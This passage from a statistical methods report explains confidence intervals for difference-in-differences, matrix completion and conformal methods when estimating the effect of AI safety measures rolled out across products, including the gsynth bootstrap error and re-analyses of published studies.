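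The test fails here because every reassigned estimate includes A's own fall. This may also explain an odd result in Austin and colleagues' analysis of minimum wages. Michigan had the largest estimated fall in teenage employment, 0.105 on a logarithmic scale, but its p-value was 0.31, while Wisconsin's smaller fall of 0.074 had a p-value of 0.02.

Conley and Taber's approach avoids the problem by ranking A's change against changes in products without the measure. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) offers another option for one treated unit in one period. It takes the launch dates as given and uses both never-treated and not-yet-treated units as the reference group. A company that reports 20 separate product-level intervals should still expect about one to miss the true effect.

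### Choosing an interval

The table below assumes no anticipation and no spillover. Unless launch dates were random, it also assumes parallel trends and that the comparison products were chosen before anyone saw the results, because pre-testing can make an interval misleading. The table's cut-offs are rough. When several methods seem reasonable, Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the largest p-value, which gives a valid test if at least one method is valid.

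| Products in total | Treated products | How the company set the dates | Defensible 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Planned in advance | None from these two products alone |
| 3 to 20 | 1 | Planned in advance | Lau and Li's, with a stated limit on the treated product's noise; often very wide |
| 4 to 20 | 2 to 5 | Planned in advance | Donald and Lang's, if shocks are roughly normal and equally variable |
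| More than 20, with at least 20 never treated | 1 to 5 | Planned in advance | Conley and Taber's for products of similar size, Ferman and Pinto's for unequal sizes; Alvarez and Ferman's versions for staggered dates |
| 20 to 50 | At least 6, with at least 6 never treated | Planned in advance | Wild cluster bootstrap or cluster jackknife |
| More than 50, of similar size | At least 20, with at least 20 never treated | Planned in advance | Clustered errors; multiplier bootstrap with a simultaneous band for an event study |
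| 3 | 2, on different dates | At random | None with finite limits, because there are only 6 assignments |
| 8 | Four waves of two, analysed until the last launch | At random | Randomisation inference, assuming a constant effect |
| More than 50 | At least 20, with at least 20 never treated | At random | Randomisation inference with estimates divided by their standard errors, or clustered errors |
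| Any number | Any number | In response to a spike in harm | None of these, because the estimate itself is biased |

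## When matrix-completion intervals are valid

Matrix completion needs its own confidence intervals because its estimates depend on estimated factors and loadings as well as on noise in the harm rates. Athey and colleagues left the theory of such intervals to future research and suggested resampling in the meantime. The analyst keeps a random subset of the untreated rates, chooses the penalty again, and refits the model. After repeating these steps several times, the analyst bases the interval on the spread of the filled-in values.

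That spread can understate the uncertainty. In the earlier example of 20 products and 24 months, each random subset kept 75% of the untreated cells, so any two subsets shared most of their data. Even for a simple average of independent numbers, the standard deviation across such subsets would be only about 0.58 times the average's true standard error. An analyst could rescale the spread to correct for the overlap, but this would not account for errors that every subset shares.

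### Errors that resampling misses

The penalty causes one such error. In the earlier table of products C, D and A, a larger penalty moved the filled-in rate from the correct 36 towards 38.5. Suppose an intermediate penalty gives 37, and the random subsets give values between 36.8 and 37.2. The interval is then narrow but excludes the correct rate of 36.

Errors in the loadings can also persist. Suppose A's true loading is 2, but noise in the months before launch leads the model to estimate 2.2. In a month when jailbreaks add 10 to the rate of a product with a loading of 1, the model overstates A's untreated rate by 2. It also overstates the rate in every later wave of jailbreaks, so averaging over months doesn't remove the error. The company can't detect the error directly, because nobody observes A's untreated rates after launch.

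An interval can also be valid for the wrong quantity. The measure's effect in a given month depends on the rate A would have had without the measure, including that month's noise. Much of the theory provides intervals for only the systematic part of that rate, meaning the product, month and factor effects without the noise.

Suppose the data determine the systematic part to within ±1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. A 95% interval for the actual untreated rate is then about ±4. More products and months would shrink the ±1, but the interval for the actual rate could not be narrower than ±3.9. Averaging over 50 treated product-months with independent noise would reduce the noise's contribution to about ±0.55. A shock that hit all the treated products at once would not average out.

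### Normal approximations for large tables

Several methods estimate the systematic part with an error that is approximately normal when the table is large enough. Jushan Bai and Serena Ng's method uses the blocks of the table with no gaps, as Bordino and colleagues summarise. In a safety rollout, it would estimate the factors from the never-treated products in all months, and the loadings from all products in the months before the first launch. Ruoxuan Xiong and Markus Pelger estimate how each pair of units moves together from the periods in which both are observed, so they can use more of a staggered table.

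With one factor, no product or month effects, and independent noise of equal variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the error for product $i$ in month $t$ is roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{v_t^2}{\sum_s v_s^2} + \frac{u_i^2}{\sum_j u_j^2}\right).$$

As before, $v$ is the size of the factor in a month and $u$ is a product's loading. The first sum runs over the months before launch and the second over the comparison products. The first term is the uncertainty about the product's loading, and the second is the uncertainty about the size of the factor in month $t$.

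Suppose $\sigma$ is 2, A's loading is 2, and there are ten comparison products with loadings of 1. The factor was 10 in each of the 12 months before launch and is 16 now. The 95% interval for A's systematic rate is ±3.1. With 40 comparison products and 48 earlier months, it would be ±1.5. The interval for A's actual untreated rate would narrow only from ±5.0 to ±4.2, because it also includes this month's noise.

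The size of the earlier waves matters as much as the number of months. If the factor had been only 1 before launch, the interval with ten comparison products and 12 months would be ±18, because a year with almost no jailbreaks provides little evidence of how A responds to them. The normal approximation would also be doubtful with a factor this weak.

Yan and Wainwright give an interval for each missing entry under staggered adoption. They prove that its width matches a theoretical lower limit, so no other formula could make it much narrower under the same assumptions. Choi and Yuan prove a normal approximation for the average over a group of units, which is closer to what a company usually wants to know.

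These results may be of little use for a table with a few dozen products. Part of the error bound in Choi and Yuan's proof grows with the fifth power of the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the systematic part. In Ben-Michael and Feller's data on gun laws and violent crime, this number was between 100 and 10,000, depending on the penalty. The fifth power of 100 is ten billion. A bound that large gives no assurance that the intervals are valid, although they may be.

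Ben-Michael and Feller also identify two gaps in the theory for staggered launches. First, Choi and Yuan allow for unequal noise across units when all treated units start together, but staggered dates still need their own version. Second, the theory covers only averages within one calendar period. An average across products three months after launch combines different calendar months, in which the factors had different sizes, so the variance formula may change.

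### Comparing a product with its own past

The method of Victor Chernozhukov, Kaspar Wüthrich and Yinchu Zhu doesn't need a formula for the variance. The analyst proposes an effect, subtracts it from the treated product's rates after launch, and fits the model to the resulting table. If the proposed effect is right, the table contains only untreated rates, and the residuals after launch should look like those before it. The interval contains every proposed effect for which the two sets of residuals look alike.

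This is a conformal method, meaning that it is based on an error's rank among comparable errors. With 19 months before launch and one after, the error for the month after launch has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest if all orderings are equally likely. A 95% interval for one month therefore needs at least 20 months of data. The method can work with few comparison products.

The residuals' behaviour has to stay stable over time, though the residuals needn't be independent. This condition would fail if attackers experimented more after launch and made the harm rate more erratic. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals*, a November 2026 paper by Ziyi Liu and Yiqing Xu, reports simulations in which the noise grew after treatment or accumulated from period to period. Intervals meant to cover the truth 90% of the time did so 72–76% of the time.

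### Comparing a product with other products

Liu and Xu rank the treated product's error among those of other products instead. For matrix completion, they use a procedure called the Jackknife+. With one treated product, A, the steps for a given month are:

1. Choose one never-treated product and hide its rates from A's launch month onward, as if it had received the measure too.
2. Leave A out and use the remaining never-treated products to predict the chosen product's hidden rate from its own earlier rates. Record the size of the error.
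3. Use the same remaining products to predict A's untreated rate from A's own earlier rates. Add and subtract the error from step 2 to get a range.
4. Repeat this for every never-treated product.
5. Combine the ranges. With 20 products in total, the 95% interval for A's untreated rate runs from the lowest end of any range to the highest.

Suppose A's observed rate is 30 and there are 19 never-treated products. The predictions for A vary between 35.5 and 36.5. The round that predicted 36.5 has the largest error, 4, and its range of 32.5 to 40.5 contains all the others. A's untreated rate is therefore between 32.5 and 40.5, so the effect is between −10.5 and −2.5. Unlike the normal approximations, this interval allows for the noise in A's own month.

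The interval can miss A's untreated rate only if A's prediction error is larger than the other product's error in all 19 rounds. If we could pair all 20 products with one another in this way, at most one could have the larger error in all of its pairings. If A is no more likely than the others to be that product, the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 20.

A 95% interval therefore needs at least 20 comparable products, counting the treated one. With 17, it includes every possible effect. With eight, the 90% interval is unbounded too, and the highest guaranteed level with finite limits is 87.5%. More months of data can improve the predictions but can't raise that level.

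The guarantee also requires A to be no harder to predict than the never-treated products. Using the same prediction method for every product doesn't ensure this. Suppose A's loading on the jailbreak factor is 4, the others' loadings average 1, and the factor is now 5 above its average before launch. Ignoring noise, difference-in-differences has an error of (4 − 1) × 5 = 15 for A, but an error near zero for a comparison product whose loading is close to the others'. An interval based on the comparison products' errors would therefore be far too narrow for A.

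Matrix completion can reduce this problem if it estimates the factor well. But new attacks may affect a company's flagship app more than the internal tools that never get the measure. Liu and Xu suggest checking whether the treated unit's loadings lie within the range of the others', and whether that unit was harder to predict in the last few periods before treatment. Passing both checks isn't proof, because neither would detect a factor that hardly varied before launch.

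Unequal noise, for instance from differences in product size, also affects whether these intervals are valid. Liu and Xu correct for it by dividing each unit's error by the typical size of its residuals before treatment. The analyst should choose this scaling before seeing the results. In their re-analysis of West Germany's economy after reunification, the unscaled intervals included zero in all 14 years, while the scaled ones excluded it in nine. The penalty also has to be set in advance, or by a rule that treats every unit alike.

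### Averages over several treated products

When several products get the measure, the analyst can compare them as a group with random, equally sized groups of never-treated products. The analyst gives each never-treated product the launch date of one of the treated products. A finite 90% interval for the average effect needs at least nine never-treated products for each treated one. A 95% interval needs at least 19, so a company with five treated products would need at least 95 never-treated ones.

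Liu and Xu's example of a staggered rollout is American state laws that let people register to vote on election day. Nine states in the data adopted such laws and 38 never did. The estimated average increase in turnout is 4.9 percentage points. However, every 90% interval for the average effect is unbounded, because the 38 states form only four groups of nine. The 80% intervals exclude zero in the first two elections after adoption and include it in the third through fifth.

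A test of no effect at all can use the data more fully. It works like the randomisation inference described earlier, but it assumes that the adopting states were as predictable as any other nine, rather than that the adoption dates were chosen at random. In 999 random assignments of the nine adoption dates, 14 estimates were at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.015.

A company with eight products can use this test at the 5% level if two of them get the measure in different months, because the launch dates can be assigned in 56 ways. As before, an interval also requires assuming that the measure has the same effect for both products and in every month.

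### An interval with an explicit allowance for bias

Alexopoulos takes a different approach and asks the analyst to state how wrong the filled-in rates could be. His 95% interval is

$$\hat\tau \pm \left(C\,\lVert H\rVert_{op} + 1.96\,\widehat{se}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is a bound on the bias, and the second is the usual allowance for noise. $H$ is a table of weights that record how much an error in each cell changes the estimate, and $\lVert H\rVert_{op}$ is its largest singular value. The error radius $C$ is the largest total error that the analyst is prepared to assume, measured by the nuclear norm of the table of differences between the true and estimated systematic rates.

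Suppose A is the only treated product and has four treated months. Each month has a weight of 1/4, so the largest singular value of $H$ is 0.5. A radius of 10 allows the model to be wrong by 5 in the same direction in all four months, because a row of four fives has a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{4 \times 5^2} = 10$. The bias limit is therefore 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 1 and the interval extends about 7 on either side. An estimate of −8 gives an interval from −15 to −1.

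The bias limit holds whether the error comes from the penalty, a poorly estimated loading or a missing factor. The interval is valid only if the error is also approximately normal and its standard error is correct. Alexopoulos assumes this rather than proving it for the factor estimator he uses.

He also adjusts the estimate to reduce the worst possible bias, using residuals from products that don't yet have the measure. In the launch pattern from the invented three-product table, A gets the classifier in month 2 and B gets it in month 4. If the model doesn't account for a wave of jailbreaks that hits both products, B's residuals in months 2 and 3 should be too high. When noise is small compared with the possible bias, the best correction subtracts an eighth of each residual from the estimated effect. If the wave adds 4 to both products' rates in months 2 to 4, this correction reduces the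 error in the average effect from 4 to 4 − (4 + 4)/8 = 3.

Alexopoulos proves that the correction has an effect only when launch dates differ. If A and B launched together, no treated product would have an untreated month after the first launch, so residuals couldn't be used to detect an error in the block that needs filling. The correction would then be zero, leaving only the allowance for bias. Even with staggered launches, the gain can be small. For the pattern above, the correction lowers the bias limit by at most 6%.

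The data can't determine the error radius, because the most important errors are in the treated cells, where nobody observes the untreated outcome. As with the bounds on violations of parallel trends, an analyst can report how large the radius would have to be to overturn the result. For the estimate of −8, that radius is about 12, which allows an error of 6 in each treated month.

In the voter registration data, Alexopoulos's interval excludes zero until the radius reaches 37.9, compared with 32.7 without the correction. To judge whether 37.9 is large, he assigned imaginary laws to states that never adopted one, in 50 different ways. In 49 of them, the interval included zero from the start or began to at a smaller radius. But a formula for tables without gaps gives a radius of 266, at which the interval for the real laws includes zero. Alexopoulos treats that figure only as a reference,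 since the formula can be too high or too low for a table with missing blocks. The strength of the turnout result therefore depends on whether the imaginary laws or the formula seems the more reasonable benchmark.

### The gsynth error

Software can also produce a bad interval if it doesn't follow the published method. Xu released gsynth, an R package for his generalised synthetic control, in March 2017. Green and Aronow (2026), in *Undocumented Behavior in the gsynth R package*, found that one combination of its settings could make standard errors far too small. By then the package was getting more than 300 downloads a week.

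The published bootstrap for generalised synthetic control has a step much like Liu and Xu's. It holds out a never-treated unit, predicts that unit as if it had been treated, and uses the errors to simulate the noise in treated units. But gsynth also offered a second estimator, IFE-EM, which fits the factors to treated units' pre-treatment periods as well as to never-treated units. When users chose this estimator with the same bootstrap, the code skipped the hold-out step and reused the in-sample residuals, which are the gaps between the model's predictions and the data used to fit it.

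Those residuals shrink as the model adds factors, even if the factors only fit noise. With enough factors, the residuals would disappear and the interval would have almost no width. Green and Aronow showed this with data that contained no effect and no factors, only noise that persisted from one period to the next. Cross-validation selected seven factors because each hidden period resembled the visible ones next to it. The model explained 99.7% of the variation in the control units. The package estimated an effect of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.006, so the interval missed the true effect of zero by a wide margin.

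They then used real data on American states and assigned imaginary policies to five states at a time. Across 16 outcomes, the 95% intervals contained the true effect of zero only 49.1% of the time on average.

Green and Aronow found four studies in the *American Political Science Review* that used the faulty combination. One fitted no factors, so overfitting couldn't have distorted its results. Green and Aronow re-analysed the other three twice, first restoring the missing step and then switching to generalised synthetic control.

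| Study | Original finding | With the missing step restored | With generalised synthetic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) | A court ruling on campaign spending led to lower corporate taxes and more business-friendly injury law | Neither effect significant | Neither effect significant |
| Alsaadi (2025) | Pro-government mobilisation rose under minority regimes that exclude a single majority group | Still significant | Not significant |
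| Eibl and Hertog (2023) | Oil-rich states provided more public goods after movements to change the regime (four outcomes) | One of four outcomes significant | None significant |

Restoring the step raised the standard error by 28% for Alsaadi's main finding, by 67% for the main corporate tax result, and by 252–402% for the four outcomes in oil-rich states. Losing significance doesn't show that an effect is zero, and some of the new intervals were wide enough to include large effects.

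In *A Response to Green and Aronow (2026)*, Xu (2026) acknowledged the error and broadly agreed with the re-analyses. He found partial exceptions, including the result on injury law, which stayed significant with two factors. But he cautioned that this outcome barely changed after the first few years, so its residuals may have been too small to measure the noise.

Xu also showed that restoring the missing step doesn't make the bootstrap valid for IFE-EM. The factors still depend on the treated units' earlier data, so the errors from the hold-out step aren't truly out of sample. In three simulations with persistent noise, the IFE-EM intervals covered the true effect 36–53% of the time with the original code and 37–55% with the step restored. Coverage was 92–99% for generalised synthetic control, which estimates its factors only from never-treated units.

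He had tested the code on data with independent noise and the correct number of factors. Coverage looked right in those tests because a separate problem made the intervals too wide. With 50 control units, the standard errors were about 1.7 times too large. Harm rates that rise and fall with long waves of jailbreaks are much closer to the case he hadn't tested.

Xu removed the faulty combination in gsynth version 1.3.1 in December 2025, before Green and Aronow found the error. The error was acknowledged in the package's documentation in March 2026. The successor package, fect, now stops with an error message if a user requests the combination. Its default cross-validation now predicts a hidden period without using that unit's later periods, which makes it less likely to choose too many factors.

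Green and Aronow also had to correct their own paper. In September 2026, they reported that an audit with language models had found misstated sample sizes and simulation settings, but that their numerical results still held. The audit also found two further undocumented steps in gsynth's bootstrap for generalised synthetic control, which their corrected version of the bootstrap had inherited. They haven't investigated how much those steps matter.

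The error didn't affect gsynth's matrix completion option. A company that uses matrix completion can now get Liu and Xu's hold-one-out intervals from fect, but it must select the group version for an average over several products. Otherwise, the package applies the single-product method to the average, where its coverage isn't guaranteed.

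## Tests on simulated data and on published studies

Green and Aronow tested the faulty gsynth intervals by assigning imaginary policies to real states. An imaginary policy has no effect, so a 95% interval should exclude zero in only about 5% of trials. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan made this kind of test famous in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004). They randomly assigned imaginary laws to American states and used survey data on women's wages to estimate each law's "effect" with difference-in-differences. With conventional standard errors, up to 45% of the laws appeared to have an effect significant at the 5% level.

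The cause was serial correlation. Clustering by state worked well with a moderate number of states, and averaging each state's data into one value before the law and one after it worked even with few states. A company can run the same test on its never-treated products to see whether its intervals are too narrow. The test can't detect the bias that arises when a company first applies the measure to the products whose harm rates are rising fastest, because random placebo laws satisfy parallel trends on average and a real launch schedule may not.

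### Artificial company accounts

Placebo laws have no effect, so they can't show whether an estimator gets a real effect right. In *How Much Should We Trust Staggered Difference-In-Differences Estimates?*, Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) added known effects to artificial data built from the accounts of American companies from 1980 to 2015, with return on assets as the outcome. They assigned companies to states at random, and in four of their six scenarios they split the states among cohorts treated in 1989, 1998 and 2007.

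TWFE was right on average when all treated companies started on the same date, even if the effect grew over time. It was also right on average with staggered dates if the effect was constant over time and equal across cohorts. In the worst scenario, the effect grew each year by 5% of a standard deviation in the first cohort, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. By 2015 the effects had reached 1.35, 0.54 and 0.09 standard deviations, but the average TWFE estimate was negative and statistically significant.

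This scenario is extreme, because every company was treated from 2007 onwards and the differences between cohorts were large. But a company could produce a similar pattern by launching a safety measure first on the products where it helps most and later on all the others. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, Sun and Abraham's and stacked regression all helped to recover the true effects. The simulation is less informative about intervals, because Baker, Larcker and Wang drew a new shock for every company each year, whereas a jailbreak can raise a harm rate for months.

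### Hiding real numbers

Researchers can also test the methods on real outcomes that no policy affected, by hiding some of them and seeing which method predicts the hidden values best. Athey and colleagues did this with two datasets. The first was cigarette sales in 38 American states over 31 years, excluding California, whose tobacco programme had prompted the original study. The second was daily returns on 2,453 stocks, from which they drew tables of 4,900 cells each, ranging from 490 stocks over 10 days to 10 stocks over 490 days.

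The tests compared matrix completion with penalized versions of the vertical and horizontal regressions described earlier. The penalty allowed both regressions to run on tables of any shape. The cigarette tests also included difference-in-differences and synthetic control.

| Table | Hidden cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette sales | 8 states, from the same early year | Vertical regression predicted best |
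| Cigarette sales | 8 states, from the same late year | All did well except difference-in-differences |
| Cigarette sales | 35 states, from random years | Matrix completion predicted best |
| Many more stocks than days | Half the stocks, second half of the period | Matrix completion matched horizontal regression; vertical did poorly |
| Many more days than stocks | Half the stocks, second half of the period | Matrix completion matched vertical regression; horizontal did poorly |
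| Similar numbers of stocks and days | Half the stocks, second half of the period | Matrix completion predicted best |

The third row is closest to a staggered safety rollout. Matrix completion had an advantage there because it also used the earlier years of states that were "treated" later. Vertical regression did about as badly as difference-in-differences.

These tests favour flexible methods more than a rollout might. Annual cigarette sales follow smooth paths over three decades, while a company may have a year of harm rates with sudden spikes. Athey and colleagues also chose at random which states and dates to hide, so those states were no harder to predict than the rest.

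Their measure of success was the typical error in a single cell, but the method that does best on that measure can differ from the one that best estimates the average effect. Suppose one method overstates every untreated rate by 2 per 10,000, while another is alternately 3 too high and 3 too low. The first has the smaller typical error, but it gets the average effect wrong by 2, while the second gets it exactly right. A company that tests methods on its own never-treated products should therefore compare errors in the average as well as in single cells.

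### An interval built from a few cohorts

A method that predicts accurately can still produce intervals that miss the true effect too often. *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, the September 2026 calibration study, simulated difference-in-differences under 6,912 combinations of conditions, with 50 to 5,000 units and 6 to 24 periods. In the staggered designs with equal effects, the 95% interval from a simplified version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method contained the true effect 90.6% of the time on average. Coverage fell below 90% in a third of the cases.

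Coverage was 85.6% with six periods and 93.4% with 24, regardless of the number of units. The simplified interval uses the spread of the cohorts' estimates to measure noise, which is unreliable when there are few cohorts, and the simulations with fewer periods had fewer cohorts. For example, with four independent and equally precise cohort estimates, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of their average contains the true value only about 86% of the time.

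This result doesn't apply to the interval in Callaway and Sant'Anna's software, which measures noise from individual units. The study recommends that interval but didn't test it across the full set of conditions. In the same staggered designs, intervals from TWFE with clustered standard errors covered the true effect 95.7% of the time, because the effects were equal and TWFE was therefore unbiased.

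With standard software and the average effect over all treated units as the target, Sun and Abraham's and Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimators gave identical, nearly unbiased results, while TWFE slightly understated the effect. This corrected the study's initial comparison, in which a simplified version of Sun and Abraham's estimator looked more biased than TWFE because the comparison wrongly used the effect on later cohorts as the target.

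The smallest simulated sample had 50 units, and few companies have that many separate products. Even with 100 units, ten periods and mild serial correlation, TWFE detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations only 20% of the time, compared with 80% of the time with 500 units.

Units that leave the data can also bias the estimate. When treated units were more likely to leave after a bad outcome, the estimated effect was about 0.05 standard deviations too small, and coverage fell to 92–94%. A company might cause this by retiring a product after a spike in harm, which leaves the spike in the data but not the recovery that might have followed. The main tests had no unit-specific trends, and launch dates didn't depend on outcomes. In a separate test with no true effect and a steady drift of 0.1 standard deviations per period, 72% of simulated studies found an effect. Among those that passed a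 pre-trend test, 25% still found one.

### When the most exposed products go first

Alexopoulos simulated a schedule closer to what a safety team might choose. His tables have 40 units and 40 periods, and a trend that affects some units more than others. Fifteen units, roughly those most exposed to the trend, get the treatment in five cohorts of three. In a safety rollout, the trend could be attackers' growing skill, and the 15 units could be the products they target most.

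He varied the strength of the trend over four levels. The table gives the range of results for 95% intervals when the true effect is 3.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Intervals that exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised synthetic control, correct number of factors | 3–70% | 1.2 | 100% |
| Generalised synthetic control, one factor too few | 0–1% | 1.5 | 100% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 10–87% | 2.1 | 99–100% |
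| Rambachan and Roth, $\bar M = 0.5$ | 100% | 6.4 | 48–65% |
| Alexopoulos, with a radius estimated from the data | 100% | 8.1 | 8–29% |

The first three methods almost always detected the effect, but that doesn't show they are reliable. The width of their intervals hardly depends on the size of the effect, so the intervals would exclude a true effect of zero about as often as they excluded the true effect of 3. Generalised synthetic control with the correct number of factors would therefore find an effect in 30–97% of studies of a useless measure. Its coverage was worst when the trend was weakest, presumably because a weak factor is hard to estimate but can still bias the result.

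The last two methods' intervals contained the true effect because they were several times wider. How often these methods detect an effect depends heavily on what the analyst assumes. In a separate run, Rambachan and Roth's method detected the effect every time when the analyst set $\bar M = 0$, but its intervals contained the true effect only 79–93% of the time. With $\bar M = 1$, it detected the effect in 1–2% of cases.

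Because Alexopoulos designed the simulation so that exposure drove adoption, it shows that these intervals can fail badly but not how often they do. He also used a factor model with a fixed number of factors, so nuclear-norm matrix completion could have better or worse coverage. The factor model did better in his placebo tests with imaginary voter registration laws, even though he gave the laws earlier dates in states where turnout had been rising faster. Generalised synthetic control's interval included the true effect of zero in 48 of 50 trials. The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator's interval included it in only 14, and the estimator's average error was 4.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 4.9-point effect that generalised synthetic control estimates for the real laws.

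### A product outside the range of the others

Intervals that compare a treated product's error with other products' errors have a different weakness. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* tested them on one treated unit with 40 periods before treatment and five after. The data contained three factors, one of which drifted over time. Untreated units' loadings on the drifting factor lay between −1 and 1, and Liu and Xu moved the treated unit's loading further and further outside that range.

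The table shows coverage for 90% Jackknife+ intervals with 38 comparison units.

| Method | Loading drawn like the others | Equal to the highest | 0.5 above | 1 above | 2 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 95.3% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 52.2% | 30.3% |
| Synthetic control | 95.1% | 90.1% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 21.0% |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | 95.1% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 83.9% | 67.5% |
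| Generalised synthetic control, one factor | 94.9% | 90.6% | 79.7% | 68.2% | 48.5% |
| IFE-EM, three factors | 94.9% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 91.6% | 87.6% |

In the first column, every method works despite serial correlation and drifting factors. In the last column, the treated unit responds to the drift about three times as strongly as any other unit, and only the model with enough factors has coverage close to 90%. Adding comparison units doesn't solve the problem. When the treated unit's loading was 2 above the highest loading among the comparison units, coverage for difference-in-differences was 33% with nine comparison units and 28% with 69.

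A flagship chat app could easily be in this position, since it may attract more attackers than any internal tool. Checks on the last few pre-treatment periods would often alert the analyst to the problem. At the largest gap, these checks rejected in 62–79% of cases for difference-in-differences and synthetic control.

These results are probably too optimistic for factor models in a rollout. Liu and Xu gave IFE-EM the correct number of factors and 40 periods before treatment to estimate the treated unit's loading, and the factors behaved the same way after treatment. A company may have 12 months of data and then face a new kind of attack. Liu and Xu also left matrix completion out of the simulation, although their method applies to it.

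When the treated unit's errors were twice as large as the other units', coverage for synthetic control with 38 comparison units fell to 73%. Dividing each error by that unit's usual error before treatment raised coverage to 96%, which supports making this adjustment when a small product has a noisy harm rate.

### Re-analysing published papers

Simulations show how methods can fail under conditions that a researcher chose. Published data can show how much the choice of estimator matters in practice, although nobody knows the true effect.

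Baker, Larcker and Wang counted 744 papers using difference-in-differences in ten leading finance and accounting journals between 2000 and 2019, of which 407 had staggered treatment. They re-analysed two of these papers, one on the deregulation of American banks and one on reforms of company boards around the world. In both, the newer estimators often failed to support the original claims. They picked these two papers to illustrate the problem, so the results don't show how common it is.

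To measure that, Hull used AI agents to search 16,094 records from ten economics journals and replicate 1,430 published regressions from 116 papers. He then compared TWFE with Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator and with the imputation estimator. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, followed the same procedure for 355 regressions from 40 papers in *Management Science* and *Marketing Science*.

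| Newer estimator compared with TWFE | Economics: Callaway and Sant'Anna | Economics: imputation | Business: Callaway and Sant'Anna | Business: imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 90 | 97 | 28 | 29 |
| Correlation of estimates | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Sign changes | 14.9% | 12.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |
| Sign changes with a significant difference | about 4% | about 3% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
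| Average increase in standard error | 40% | 9% | 61% | 30% |

Many of the sign changes in economics are harmless. Some come from averages over the periods before treatment, where the true value should be near zero and the sign is mostly noise. Excluding these averages lowers the shares to 12.3% and 8.2%. Hull also used a statistical model to separate noise from real differences between the estimators' targets. The model implies a 0.7–2.4% chance that TWFE gives a significant result with the opposite sign to the newer estimator's target.

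Negative weights were also small in economics, making up only 1.4% of the total absolute weight in the typical TWFE regression. The share is 8.3% in the invented three-product table, and 25% if the never-treated product C is removed. In Hull's data, TWFE and the newer estimators disagreed most when this share was high.

If an estimator's standard error is 40% larger, a study needs about twice as much independent data to reach the same precision. For the imputation estimator in economics, the 9% increase corresponds to about a fifth more data, so the protection imputation offers there usually requires little extra data.

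Both studies excluded comparisons in which fewer than about ten clusters effectively determined the estimate, or in which one cluster had more than a quarter of the influence. A company with six products, or with one dominant app, would have been excluded, so the reassuring results in economics provide little evidence about rollouts at such a company.

### Why business studies disagree more

On average, 38% of observations in the business papers were never treated, compared with about 40% in economics. But negative weights made up 5.4% of the total in the typical business regression, nearly four times the share in economics. The correlation between TWFE and Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator was 0.94 among the third of business regressions with the smallest negative weights and 0.42 among the third with the largest.

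Most of the disagreement came from unbalanced panels, in which units enter or leave during the study. These made up about 85% of the business comparisons. In business studies with balanced panels, the correlations with TWFE were 0.92 for Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator and 0.99 for imputation, similar to those in economics. In unbalanced panels, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.55.

The estimators can give different results when products enter or leave the panel. Suppose a cohort contains two products with harm rates of 20 and 40, and the company retires the second just as it launches a useless classifier in the first. The cohort's average rate falls from 30 to 20. If harm rates in the comparison products don't change, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, in the form that both studies used for unbalanced panels, gives an effect of −10. TWFE and imputation correctly give zero because they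 compare the remaining product with its own past.

Estimates also depend on how the software is set to handle missing units. One common package drops every unit that is missing in any period, while another keeps units that appear in both periods of each comparison. Proserpio found that two ways of handling missing units gave estimates with opposite signs in one of the most unbalanced panels. A company that adds or retires products during a rollout should therefore check which products each estimate includes.

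Entry and exit can't fully explain the disagreement, because unbalanced panels in economics still had correlations of about 0.9, and imputation also disagreed with TWFE in the business sample even though both compare units with themselves. Disagreement also came from designs without never-treated units, where the correlations were 0.33 for Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator (66 comparisons) and −0.05 for imputation (74 comparisons). With other features held constant, the lack of never-treated units raised the chance of a sign change for imputation by about 45 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 20. It didn't clearly predict sign changes for Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator.

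All the comparisons without never-treated units came from five papers, so a few unusual studies could account for much of this pattern. When Proserpio removed one paper at a time, the whole-sample correlation for imputation ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. The direction of the difference from economics seems fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

Some disagreement may come from how the estimators handle control variables. Proserpio re-analysed 12 papers that adjusted for characteristics that change over time. Imputation with the same controls almost always agreed with TWFE, changing the sign in 3% of comparisons, while Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator changed it in 29%. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator used the controls' values from before treatment, and the other two used current values. In a safety rollout, current values can mislead if the measure affects them. For example, a filter that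 drives away abusive users may also change the share of new users, so adjusting for that share could distort the estimated effect.

### Which sample a safety rollout resembles

A safety measure is a feature that a firm launches in its own products, which makes it closer in several ways to the business sample. Firms open and close products far more often than countries create or abolish states. They often extend a successful feature to every product, leaving no never-treated group. They can also start where they expect the largest benefit, which makes effects differ between cohorts. I therefore expect TWFE and the newer estimators to disagree in a safety rollout more often than Hull's figures suggest.

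The resemblance is limited. Accounting papers supplied about a third of the regressions from *Management Science* and marketing papers only about a ninth, so many of the treatments weren't product features. The sample also depends on which authors could share their data. Of the 92 papers with a suitable design, 18 came with synthetic or disguised data, often because the original data were proprietary, so studies that use a technology company's internal records are probably among the hardest to re-analyse.

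### When every estimator agrees

If TWFE, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator and imputation all agree, a company can be fairly confident that negative weights haven't distorted the result, but the estimate may still be wrong. In the earlier example of uneven adaptation, the classifier lowered product A's harm rate by 5, but without it A's rate would have risen faster than product C's. All three estimators give an average effect of −1 over the three treated months, because they all assume that A would have followed C's trend.

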